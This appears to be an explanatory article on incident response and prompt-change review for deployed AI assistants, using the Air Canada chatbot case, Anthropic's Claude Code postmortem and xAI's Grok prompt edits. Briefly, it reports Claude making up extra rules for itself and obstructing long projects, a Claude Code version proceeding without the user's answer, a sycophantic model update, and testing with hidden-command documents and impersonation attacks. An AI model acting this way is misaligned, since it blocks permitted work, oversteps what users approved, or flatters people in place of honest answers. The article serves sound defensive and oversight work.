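# Incident response and prompt review for deployed AI assistants

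## What counts as an incident in a deployed assistant?

Incident response for AI assistants is the procedure an organisation follows when its chatbot gives harmful, false or forbidden replies. Prompt review is the organisation's routine for rereading, testing and correcting the written instructions that steer the chatbot. Airlines, charities and city governments now use language models to answer the public directly. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to generate a reply, one fragment of a word at a time. It composes a new answer every time, whereas older chatbots matched each question to an answer that someone had written beforehand. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, a technical report from the American research organisation MITRE, warn that organisations running language-model chatbots find their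 output hard to predict.

Incidents in a deployed assistant can be hard to recognise because the assistant can make an error, such as inventing a refund policy, without crashing.

### The parts of an assistant

The model is only one part of the assistant a customer talks to. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) counts prompts, safety policies, retrieval components, memory, tool interfaces, monitoring and human operators as parts of the same system. An invented example shows how the main parts combine.

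Suppose a ferry company, Harbour Line, runs an assistant on a model that it rents from an AI company. The system prompt, meaning the standing written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, reads:

> You are the customer assistant of Harbour Line. Answer only questions about our sailings, tickets and refunds. Rely on the help-centre passages supplied with each question, and do not guess at a policy they do not cover. Use the booking lookup to check a fare. Never promise a refund; explain how to apply for one.

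A customer writes that her father has died, that she cannot make Friday's crossing, and that she would like a refund. The surrounding software attaches her booking number to the message. An input filter, a small program that screens messages for abuse or danger, then checks whether the message is about suicide. If the filter wrongly flags it, the customer receives a prewritten crisis message and the model never processes her request.

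This time the filter lets the message through. A search component returns two passages from the company's help centre: the current refund rules, and a 2023 page about compassionate refunds that nobody deleted when the policy ended. The software joins the system prompt, the passages and the customer's message into one long text and sends it to the model. The model first outputs a request to use the booking lookup tool, so the software runs the lookup and adds the result, which shows a non-refundable fare. The model then replies that her fare is normally non-refundable, but that she can apply for a compassionate refund within 60 days of the sailing, and provides the form. An output filter scans the reply for insults and card numbers and finds none, so the software displays the reply.

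The reply is false, even though it is polite, relies on a company document, and breaks none of the prompt's instructions. Stanley and Lettie divide the same process into six phases. Harbour Line skipped the one in which a person reviews the answer before the customer sees it.

The outdated page caused the error here, but a fault in any other part could have put nearly the same sentence on the screen.

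| Part | How it could produce the wrong refund answer | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It misstates a correct passage or fills a gap with a plausible rule | Provider |
| System prompt | An edit removed the line against guessing | Deployer |
| Script | A reply written for the old policy still appears when someone mentions a death | Deployer |
| Retrieved documents | The 2023 page is still in the help centre | Deployer |
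| Tools | The lookup returns the wrong type of fare | Deployer, or whoever runs the booking system |
| Filters | The output filter cuts the sentence that held the exception | Provider and deployer, each for its own filters |
| Surrounding software | It drops the second half of a long passage | Deployer or its contractor |

### Who controls which part

The provider develops the model or assistant and supplies it to others. The deployer puts an assistant in front of its own users, often on a provider's model. Harbour Line is a deployer. It can rewrite its prompt and delete the old page in a couple of minutes, but it cannot retrain the model, and it may not know exactly what the provider changed in the latest version.

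The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, which Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics (ODGA) wrote for public agencies, lists practical steps within a deployer's control. Under the template, an agency updates the system prompt, removes faulty data from the retrieval system, revokes access credentials, or returns to an earlier validated model if the problem began with a model update. If the system belongs to a third party, the agency also contacts the vendor. A deployer can only return to a model version that the provider still offers.

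The table shows the usual division, but contracts can change it. Some vendors supply a finished assistant, including its prompt, as with Tessa, a chatbot that a separate company operated for an eating-disorder charity. The deployer may then be able to do little except turn the assistant off.

When control is split between the deployer and the provider, the evidence of an incident is split too. The deployer gets the complaints, but the provider may be the only one to notice that several customers' assistants went wrong in the same week. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no single organisation can observe every sign of harm, because the signs are scattered among cloud companies, model providers and the businesses that build on them.

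### Incident, near miss, regression, severity

The most widely used official definition comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: harm to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial loss counts as harm to property. The harm must have happened. An event that could plausibly have led to harm, such as a near miss, is an "AI hazard".

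The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of AI failures. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The harm need only be alleged because the editors record what public sources report and do not rule on whether it is true. A system is implicated if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a bank clerk who stops a transfer to a fraudster. If a built-in safeguard prevented the damage, the event usually does not qualify.

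The two definitions part ways quickly when applied to Harbour Line.

| Event | OECD definition | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| The customer cancels on the strength of the false reply and loses her fare | Incident | Incident |
| A ticket clerk spots the false reply and warns her in time | Hazard | Near harm, so an incident |
| The output filter blocks the reply | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually not near harm |
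| Nobody acts on the reply | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually an "issue" or a product error |
| The assistant is offline for an afternoon | Neither, unless harm follows | Outside scope, unless serious consequences follow |

Both definitions serve their purpose of letting governments and researchers compare events across countries and companies, but neither suits Harbour Line very well. The OECD wording does not count a broken rule as an incident in itself. If the assistant starts giving customers legal advice that its prompt forbids, and the advice is sound, no incident has occurred. Atherton and McGregor exclude by default a false answer that nobody relied on, though such an answer can warn a deployer before anyone is harmed. Both bodies also depend on publicity for much of what they collect. The OECD's own incident monitor finds its cases in news reports, which seldom cover something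 as small as one passenger's lost fare. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that these cases are probably only a subset of all incidents.

So an operator needs a wider definition. For an organisation running an assistant, an incident is an event in which the assistant causes harm or breaks the rules set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but that somebody caught, or that did no harm: the blocked reply, for instance, or the outdated page that turned up in the search and that the model happened not to use. It deserves a record because the page will turn up again tomorrow. (The legal categories that oblige a company to notify an authority are a separate matter, and mostly narrower.)

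A regression occurs when a change reduces the quality or safety of something that worked before. For example, after Harbour Line shortens its prompt, the assistant might stop mentioning the deadline for refund claims. Customers may not have missed any deadlines yet. Atherton and McGregor would not count this as an incident because they exclude degraded performance, but under the Virginia template, a fall in output quality below an agency's accuracy threshold is a reason to start the incident procedure.

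An incident's severity level determines how fast people must act and whom they must alert. Virginia ODGA's template uses three levels. Exposing the personal information of 100 or more people to an unauthorised AI system is critical, 10 to 99 people is high, and fewer than ten is medium. Those thresholds are easy to apply, but the scale is much harder to apply to wrong answers. Significantly inaccurate information that somebody catches before it affects a decision is "high", and minor errors that staff find and correct are "medium", but the sample conditions don't cover a seriously wrong answer that a member of the public believed and acted on. By the scale's own logic, that answer should rank above one that somebody caught, which would put a disputed ferry ticket level with a large data leak. The template's worked example also seems inconsistent with its conditions. It rates a fraud detector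 that wrongly flags 50 benefit applications and delays them as "high", although significantly inaccurate automated decisions about benefits appear under "critical". A deployer whose main risk is bad advice will have to write its own scale, with grades based on how many people received the answer, what they stood to lose and whether the company can put it right.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-documented small incident of this kind reached British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The facts and figures come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision that a single member, Christopher Rivers, made on written evidence.

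Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the site, where the policy excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt bought the outbound ticket for 794.98 Canadian dollars and the return ticket five days later for 845.38, then applied for the refund on 17 November.

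Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails for months. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the reply. Three days later a representative pointed to the link, admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", and wrote that the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline did not give Moffatt a refund.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, that terms in its tariff protected it, and that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not supply the tariff terms. Rivers took the third argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything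 on the website. The correct information was on a page one click away, but Rivers found that Air Canada had not explained why a customer should trust one part of its site over another, or check one against the other.

That established negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what he calculated Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. With interest and fees, the order came to $812.02.

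Nothing in the evidence suggests a technical fault. The chatbot was available, answered the question, and linked to the right page. The parties filed no system logs, so it is only an inference that an operator watching uptime, response times and error counts would have seen nothing unusual. The answer was wrong because it conflicted with the airline's policy, which those metrics don't measure. The warning came through customer correspondence, and the airline acknowledged it 89 days after the conversation.

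Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it ran, which limits what anyone can learn from the case. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot used artificial intelligence at all. Stanley and Lettie nonetheless include the case among their examples of what goes wrong when language models answer the public. The chatbot may have been an older scripted system with an outdated sentence in it. The distinction did not affect liability, but it would matter a great deal for the repair, because a faulty script gives the same wrong answer to everyone who triggers it, and an engineer can find the error by asking the question once.

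### Why the fault may not come back

With ordinary software, an engineer who repeats the steps that led to a fault will usually see it again. A language model's fault may not recur, because at each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software commonly picks among them partly at random. The same input can therefore produce a correct reply one time and a false one the next.

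One clean rerun after a complaint is very weak evidence that the customer got it wrong, because the error may appear in only a small fraction of replies. If that fraction is *p* and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that *n* attempts all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the error appears in 2 per cent of replies, an engineer who asks the question 50 times has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing it, and needs 149 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Meanwhile, an assistant that answers the question a thousand times a day misleads about twenty people daily.

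Investigators can rarely test the assistant under the original conditions. By the time they start, a colleague may have edited the prompt, the search may return different passages, the booking may have changed, and the provider may have replaced the model. Turning down the randomness, where the provider allows it, makes the tests more repeatable but does not undo these changes. Investigators need the exact text that the model received and the versions of the model and prompt that were running at the time. Sidhu and colleagues want operators to preserve that kind of context, but they note that deployers cannot always monitor everything users put into a conversation, and that storing what they can monitor raises privacy problems. Without such records, an investigation depends on what the user happened to keep, such as the screenshot that Moffatt had saved.

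## How is a prompt change tested before release?

Editing the prompt is often the quickest way to fix a problem with an assistant, but it can easily cause new ones. The model receives the whole prompt in every conversation, so a line added to fix one kind of reply can change all the others.

### One new line at Harbour Line

Suppose passengers of Harbour Line, the invented ferry company, complain that the assistant's replies fill their phone screens. A manager proposes adding this line to the system prompt: "Keep every reply under 60 words."

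The team first writes down what the line is for and what it must not damage. "Shorter replies" is too vague to test, but the team could test whether the typical reply gets a third shorter while every answer about refunds still gives the 28-day deadline for claims. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, a technical report on testing applications built on language models, recommends turning broad goals into testable requirements like this. For instance, "accurate" becomes a rule that dates and numbers must match the source document.

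The new prompt then gets a version number and a record of its full text, the reason for the edit and the exact name of the model. For example, prompt 15 might be prompt 14 plus one line. If a colleague adds a second edit to version 15, nobody will know which of the two caused a drop in quality.

Next, the team runs both versions on each model in use through an evaluation suite, a fixed set of test cases with scoring rules. Each model needs testing because a line that works well on one can make another's replies worse. One case might involve a passenger who missed the 9.15 sailing and wants her money back. The reply passes if it gives the deadline, links to the claim form and doesn't promise a refund. A program can check the reply for "28 days", but a person, or a second language model with a scoring guide, has to judge whether the explanation is clear.

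*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists six risks, with tests for each, as a starting point for choosing test cases. Zhou derived the risks from earlier research and from work on an assistant inside a clinical research platform. The examples in the right-hand column are Harbour Line's.

| Risk | Proposed test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Questions with facts that experts require in the answer | A refund reply must give the deadline |
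| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the assistant should refuse or redirect | "Can I sail a week after heart surgery?" |
| Privacy and security breaches | Fictitious personal data planted in the system, and documents with hidden commands | A user asks for another passenger's booking |
| Bias | Pairs of questions that differ only in a personal characteristic | The same claim under an English and a Polish name |
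| Instability after a change | A frozen regression suite | Every question the assistant once got wrong |
| Deliberate misuse | Attacks that testers invent, kept as permanent cases when they succeed | A user poses as the manager and demands a refund promise |

Zhou's frozen suite combines the most valuable cases from the other tests with failures the team has seen. The team reruns it whenever the prompt, the model, the search ranking or a large part of the documents changes. Two correct replies may share hardly any words, so the checks test for broken constraints and ignore wording. Zhou sets no pass marks and acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations. The framework works as a checklist, but there is no evidence so far that teams who follow it have fewer incidents.

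If version 15 scores worse, ablation can help find the cause. Ablation means removing one part, such as a line of the prompt, and running the suite again to measure its effect. For example, Harbour Line's prompt might already contain an instruction to restate the customer's question. Under a 60-word limit, the restated question could leave no room for the deadline, and removing either instruction would bring the deadline back. Long prompts need many runs. Testing each line of a 40-line prompt once takes 40 extra runs of the suite, and testing every pair takes 780 more.

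Then people who know the work try the assistant by hand. Refund clerks hold whole conversations with it, as confused or angry passengers would, and run into problems for which nobody had written a test case. Their doubts have to count in the release decision. (OpenAI released its sycophantic update of April 2025 although some expert testers had felt that something was off.)

The team now begins a gradual rollout, starting with a small share of users. A feature flag makes this easy because it is a software switch that turns a change on or off for chosen users without a new release. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, added nearly 200 such flags during a two-week effort to speed up its Claude website and desktop app, according to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026). Its employees received the riskiest changes first. Zhou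 wants teams to set the conditions for stopping a gradual rollout before it begins.

Between stages, the team monitors the release for a time that engineers call a soak period. Its length should depend on how long a fault takes to show. A passenger who isn't told about the refund deadline loses nothing until the 29th day, so waiting a weekend would reveal very little. Harbour Line would do better to count how many refund replies mention the deadline, which it can do from the first hour.

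Version 14 stays ready throughout, so the team can return to it (roll back) by flipping the flag. A rollback stops new bad replies, but passengers who have already received one still need a correction.

### Three faults in Claude Code

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of a prompt change that passed its tests and still did damage. Claude Code, one of its products, lets programmers hand tasks to a model, which then reads files, runs commands and edits the code. In March and April 2026 users complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem dated 23 April 2026, traces the complaints to three separate changes. (A postmortem is a written account, made after an incident, of what happened, why, and what will change.)

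| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Removal of old reasoning after a break | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because some users had waited so long on high that the screen seemed frozen. In its own tests, medium had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and in April the company restored the higher one. The tests had shown the drop in quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much its customers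 would mind.

The 26 March change applied to sessions left idle for more than an hour. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each request, so the model has a record of why it made its edits. Anthropic wanted to drop the old reasoning once, when the user came back, to make the restart quicker and cheaper, but a bug dropped it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of that record, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make strange choices of tool. The bug also kept requests from using the cache that makes repeated requests cheaper, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits early.

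This bug had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by staff. Engineers then struggled to reproduce it because it appeared only in stale sessions and an unrelated experiment with message queues was running on Anthropic's internal systems. A separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

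Willison (2026), an independent software developer, estimated in his blog post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he spent more time in stale sessions than in fresh ones. He had 11 stale sessions open as he wrote. Anthropic called such sessions a corner case, so a test suite that covers only what the supplier considers typical use would have missed most of his work.

The third fault was a prompt change, and it resembles Harbour Line's. Opus 4.7, a new model, tended to write at length. While preparing its release, Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt, instructing the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and "keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail". Staff tested the prompt for several weeks, and the evaluations they ran showed no regression. Anthropic released the limit with the model on 16 April.

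During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that a line limiting the length of responses caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed that line in the 20 April release. According to the postmortem, the harm came from the limit combined with other prompt changes. The limit also applied to two older models, although it was meant to correct the wordiness of the new one.

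The three faults affected different users on different schedules, and from outside they looked like one vague decline. Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March, but at first it could not tell them from normal variation in user feedback or reproduce the problems through its evaluations or its staff's own use.

### Have the promised controls held?

Anthropic promised to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. It had also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It promised to limit instructions meant for one model to that model, and to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers have. Any change that might trade intelligence for another benefit would go through a soak period, a broader suite of evaluations and a gradual rollout.

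Later descriptions of the team's work show some of this. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, a post on the team's blog, Wang (2026) writes that the team aims to minimise human review time without increasing reverts or incidents. The Japanese technology site @IT summarises that post in detail in *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*. New behaviour usually reaches employees first, behind a flag, and then moves through a "latest" and a "stable" release channel. The team also keeps a test set of code changes that once caused incidents or needed reversal, and uses it to score its automated code reviewer daily and after every change to the reviewer's prompt, tools or model. This is very close to what Zhou proposes. The summary does not cover soak periods or per-model evaluations of Claude Code's own prompt.

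The only outcome figures come from the company. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that the number of code changes the team merged more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. Those figures cover all code, not just prompts. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The team also reverts a change only if somebody notices the fault, and a small loss of quality like the one in April can go unnoticed.

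On 1 July 2026, Anthropic shipped a version of Claude Code that went ahead on its own if the user had not answered its question within about 60 seconds. Alders (2026), a developer who reconstructed the episode in *Claude Code*, found that the documentation was updated only afterwards. Sometime after the postmortem, Anthropic cut 80% of Claude Code's system prompt because, one of its engineers said, its newest models "want a smaller system prompt". The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that reason but not how the team tested the cut. In November, users complained that Claude obstructed long machine-learning projects. Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026) relays Anthropic's explanation that, during long tasks, Claude sometimes makes up extra rules for itself and keeps following them after they stop being useful.

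The April repair may also have been incomplete. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites a Reddit user who found that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced their removal. InfoQ takes the success of that user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround countered five faults at once, so its success doesn't show what effect the length limit had.

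Anthropic has put staged release into practice. The company's figures don't measure whether the prompt tests catch small regressions, so that remains unknown. None of the later episodes traces to a system prompt line that had passed the new tests, which is only mildly encouraging.

### How many cases does a test need?

Weeks of testing can miss a drop in performance if the test suite has too few cases. Suppose the old prompt passes 80% of all possible cases and the new one passes 77%. On a suite of 100 cases, the new prompt would pass three fewer on average, and chance alone can easily produce or hide a gap of that size.

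Statisticians plan a test by fixing two error rates. At 5% significance, a test of two equally good prompts raises a false alarm one time in twenty. At 80% power, it detects a real fall of the stated size four times in five. If each version gets its own random sample of cases, the number needed per version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates. With 0.80 and 0.77, this gives 7.85 × 0.337 / 0.0009, or about 2,900 cases for each version.

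Much of that number pays for luck in the draw, because one version may happen to get the harder questions. Running both versions on the same cases removes this source of error. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, the new prompt fails 40 that the old one passed and passes 10 that the old one failed. The pass rate has again fallen by three points, but the two versions differ on only 50 cases, and the other 950 contribute no noise to the comparison. If D is the share of cases on which the versions differ and d is the fall in the pass rate, the number of cases becomes

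n = 7.85 × (D − d²) / d²

| Share of cases on which the versions differ | Passed before, fail now | Failed before, pass now | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% | about 430 |
| 10% | 6.5% | 3.5% | about 860 |
| 20% | 11.5% | 8.5% | about 1,740 |
| 33.8% | 18.4% | 15.4% | about 2,940 |

In the bottom row, one version's result on a case doesn't help predict the other's, and the saving disappears. Randomness in a language model's replies reduces the saving in the same way. A team can measure this randomness by running the old version twice. If the two runs give different results on 10% of the cases, the team should plan for at least 860 cases, or run each case several times and compare the averages.

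Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases for a suite that runs on every change and considers that enough to detect regressions with statistical confidence, but it is enough only for large regressions. If each version runs on a separate sample of 100 cases, a statistical test at the usual error rates reliably detects a fall in the pass rate from 80% to about 62%. If both versions run on the same 100 cases and their results differ on a tenth of them, the test detects a fall of eight or nine percentage points.

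A gradual rollout is too slow to make up for a test suite that misses small declines. If Harbour Line's assistant holds 1,000 conversations a day and 5% of customers get the new prompt, the company needs about a month to detect a three-point fall, even when it compares those customers with all the others. Somebody would also have to grade the conversations. The suite therefore has to find small failures, though a rollout is still good at exposing large or unforeseen ones.

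Anthropic did not state in its postmortem whether the 3% drop was absolute or relative. From a score of 80%, an absolute drop would give 77% and a relative drop 77.6%. Detecting the relative drop with separate samples would require about 4,500 cases per version. Anthropic also did not report the starting score, number of cases or margin of error. Its engineers found the drop in one of several evaluations, so it could have been a false alarm. When 20 independent evaluations are run on a harmless change, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%. However, the drop appeared on two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Withdrawing the line was still sensible, because a rollback had little downside and users were already complaining.

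### An improvement that harms another task

A suite can also miss a regression because it contains the wrong kind of case. Commey's experiment, though small, shows how easily that happens.

The study ran two small language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a desktop computer and tested them on three tasks with 30 cases each. In the extraction task, the model had to turn a text, such as an invoice, into data in a strict format. In the document task, it had to answer from supplied passages and cite them. The instruction task tested formatting rules and refusals. Simple programs scored the outputs, and a case passed only if it met every check.

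Commey compared a plain baseline prompt with four variations: a short added sentence about following instructions, general rules appended to the user's message, a full "improved" system prompt, and guidance worded to avoid conflicting with the task. The table gives the number of cases passed out of 30.

| Model and task | Baseline | Short addition | General rules | Full new prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
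|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, documents | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, documents | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The general rules cut Qwen's score on the document task from 26 to 9 but raised Llama's from 19 to 22, which is a good reason to test a prompt on each model in use. An overall average would have hidden almost all of Qwen's decline. Across the three tasks, Qwen passed 50 of 90 cases with the baseline and 48 with the general rules. With the full new prompt, it passed 65 of 90, despite passing ten fewer document cases than with the baseline. A company whose assistant answers from help-centre pages, as Harbour Line's does, would have released a much worse product if it had relied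 on that total.

Llama's fall from 19 to 16 on the document task could easily be chance. Even if three cases got worse and none got better, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided one time in four. The large gains in extraction come mostly from a weak baseline, which let the models wrap their data in extra text that broke the required format. Commey acknowledges several limits. The same person wrote the prompts, the cases and the checks, many cases are variants made from templates, and each ran only once per prompt. The document checks look for citation marks and expected terms, not whether an answer is faithful to its source. Larger models may also react differently. The experiment shows that an edit that reads like an obvious improvement can seriously harm one task, but it doesn't show how often prompt edits backfire in commercial products.

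### Is all this worth it for a small edit?

Many engineers would object that such a procedure is far too slow for a one-line change. A team that edits its prompt twice a week can't wait a month each time, and customers have to live with the fault until the edit is released. Adam Wolff, an engineer on the Claude Code team, made a broader case for speed in *Engineering at AI Speed*, a talk at a 2025 software conference. He argued that once code takes almost no effort to write, the speed of learning is the only competitive advantage left. He recommended having the company's own staff use new features heavily and quickly removing whatever fails.

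Engineers can remove a faulty change quickly only if they discover it quickly, which they did not always do in the spring of 2026. Staff used Claude Code every day, but often not the version customers had, and the reasoning bug lasted 15 days. The length limit lasted only four days, largely because engineers were already looking for the cause of earlier complaints.

Cost is a weaker objection to automated scoring than to human scoring. Drawing on earlier studies, Commey estimates that scoring 1,000 replies costs roughly $10 to $50 with a language model and $1,000 or more with people. Comparing two prompts on 430 cases produces 860 replies, which a model could score for under $50. Most of the expense comes from writing good cases and checking the automated scores against human judgement, and a team can reuse that work for later edits and model updates.

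Zhou's answer to the objection is to scale the tests to the risk. A new model provider or a wider purpose for the assistant would require the full regression suite and a fresh round of simulated attacks. Minor prompt tweaks might need only part of the suite and some monitoring. Deciding what counts as minor is difficult. Anthropic's length limit was two short sentences, so it would have gone into the lightest category by word count. A better guide is how many replies the edit can affect and how much a wrong one could harm the customer. For Harbour Line, the tiers might look like this:

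| Edit | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the name of a port | Automated suite | Normal monitoring |
| Add a rule about taking bicycles on board | Automated suite, new cases about bicycles, a short trial by a clerk | A few days with a small share of customers |
| Limit the length of every reply | Full suite on each model, ablation, long conversations with refund clerks | Staff first, then 5% of customers, with a count of replies that omit the deadline |

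Emergency edits during an incident need a faster route and separate rules. For all other changes, collecting small edits and testing them together once a month reduces the number of test runs. But if the combined version scores worse, the team has to search it line by line for the harmful edit, and the harmless edits have to wait too.

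## Who may change a prompt, and who checks the change?

Testing protects customers only if every edit goes through it. An engineer at Harbour Line who can edit the live prompt directly can bypass the company's evaluation suite.

### Controls on an edit

Harbour Line first needs to name one owner for the prompt, who is responsible for its text and decides who may propose edits. The head of customer service would suit the job better than the engineer who installed the assistant, because most of the prompt's lines concern what the company promises its passengers.

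Whoever writes an edit should not also approve it. The approver reads the new line alongside the test results and decides whether the company wants the assistant to behave that way. Even a very small team can do this, because the approver doesn't need to know any code. A refund clerk, for example, can judge a line about refunds. Reading doesn't replace testing, though, because a line can look harmless and still cause problems, as Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code did.

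Software should enforce the rule that edits need approval, because the rule otherwise works only while everybody obeys it. The assistant can load its prompt from a repository, a store that keeps every version of a text, and the repository can reject a new version until a second person has approved it. Nobody then has permission to edit the live copy directly. An administrator can usually switch this block off, so doing that should alert the owner. A monitoring program can also compare the live prompt with the last approved version every few minutes and raise an alarm if they differ.

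The repository also serves as a log, adding the author, approver and time of each edit to the text and reason that the team already records for each version. Authors must not be able to alter the log afterwards. If the software also stores the prompt version with each conversation, investigators can identify which customers received replies under a faulty version.

Emergencies need a faster route. Suppose that late on a Saturday the assistant starts telling passengers that a cancelled sailing is running. One person on call should be able to return to the previous prompt alone, because somebody has already approved that text. A newly written line still needs a second person, who can approve it by phone after a short automated test. Within three working days the owner puts the line through the full review and keeps, rewrites or removes it. (Automatic expiry sounds tidier, but it could bring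 the original fault back in the middle of a weekend.)

Anthropic's published prompts for Claude probably contain quick fixes of this kind. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt*, asked whether Anthropic added its "hotfixes" one by one or tested them in batches. A month later, Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, found that the next model's prompt contained none of the old hotfixes. The new model could count the R's in "strawberry" without the extra help. Breunig takes the removals as confirmation that the hotfixes were stopgaps. Outsiders cannot see who approved them or how Anthropic tested them.

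### The February instruction

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develops the chatbot Grok, which also answers posts on the social network X. In 2025 xAI blamed three embarrassing episodes on Grok's prompt, and each exposed a different gap in its controls.

In February, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He blamed an employee who had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

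The instruction and its effect are therefore well established. The claims that the employee acted alone and that Musk was not involved rest on Babuschkin's word.

Requiring a second person's approval would probably have stopped this edit, if that person had shared Babuschkin's later view that it conflicted with the company's values. But Babuschkin didn't announce any new control. He wrote that "the system is working as it should" and that he was glad xAI kept its prompts open. His assessment seems too generous, because users caught the edit only after it had changed Grok's answers.

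### The edit of 14 May

Less than three months later, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and the number of times HBO had renamed its streaming service. Users posted the replies and CNBC reproduced them, so the evidence for the behaviour doesn't depend on xAI's account.

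In a statement that VentureBeat published in full, xAI wrote that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of its Grok bot on X at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had circumvented xAI's review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code and its history, so that the public could review every change. It also promised further checks to keep employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

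xAI did not name the person, publish the offending text or explain how the edit had got past the review. The statement also doesn't mention when or how the company reversed it.

Some people tried to fill these gaps by asking Grok. CNBC asked whether it had been programmed to promote the claim, and the reply was no. Later, Grok generated a post blaming a "rogue employee". Both answers are weak evidence, because a model has no access to its maker's edit log unless someone gives it the log. Grok may have been repeating what people were writing on X.

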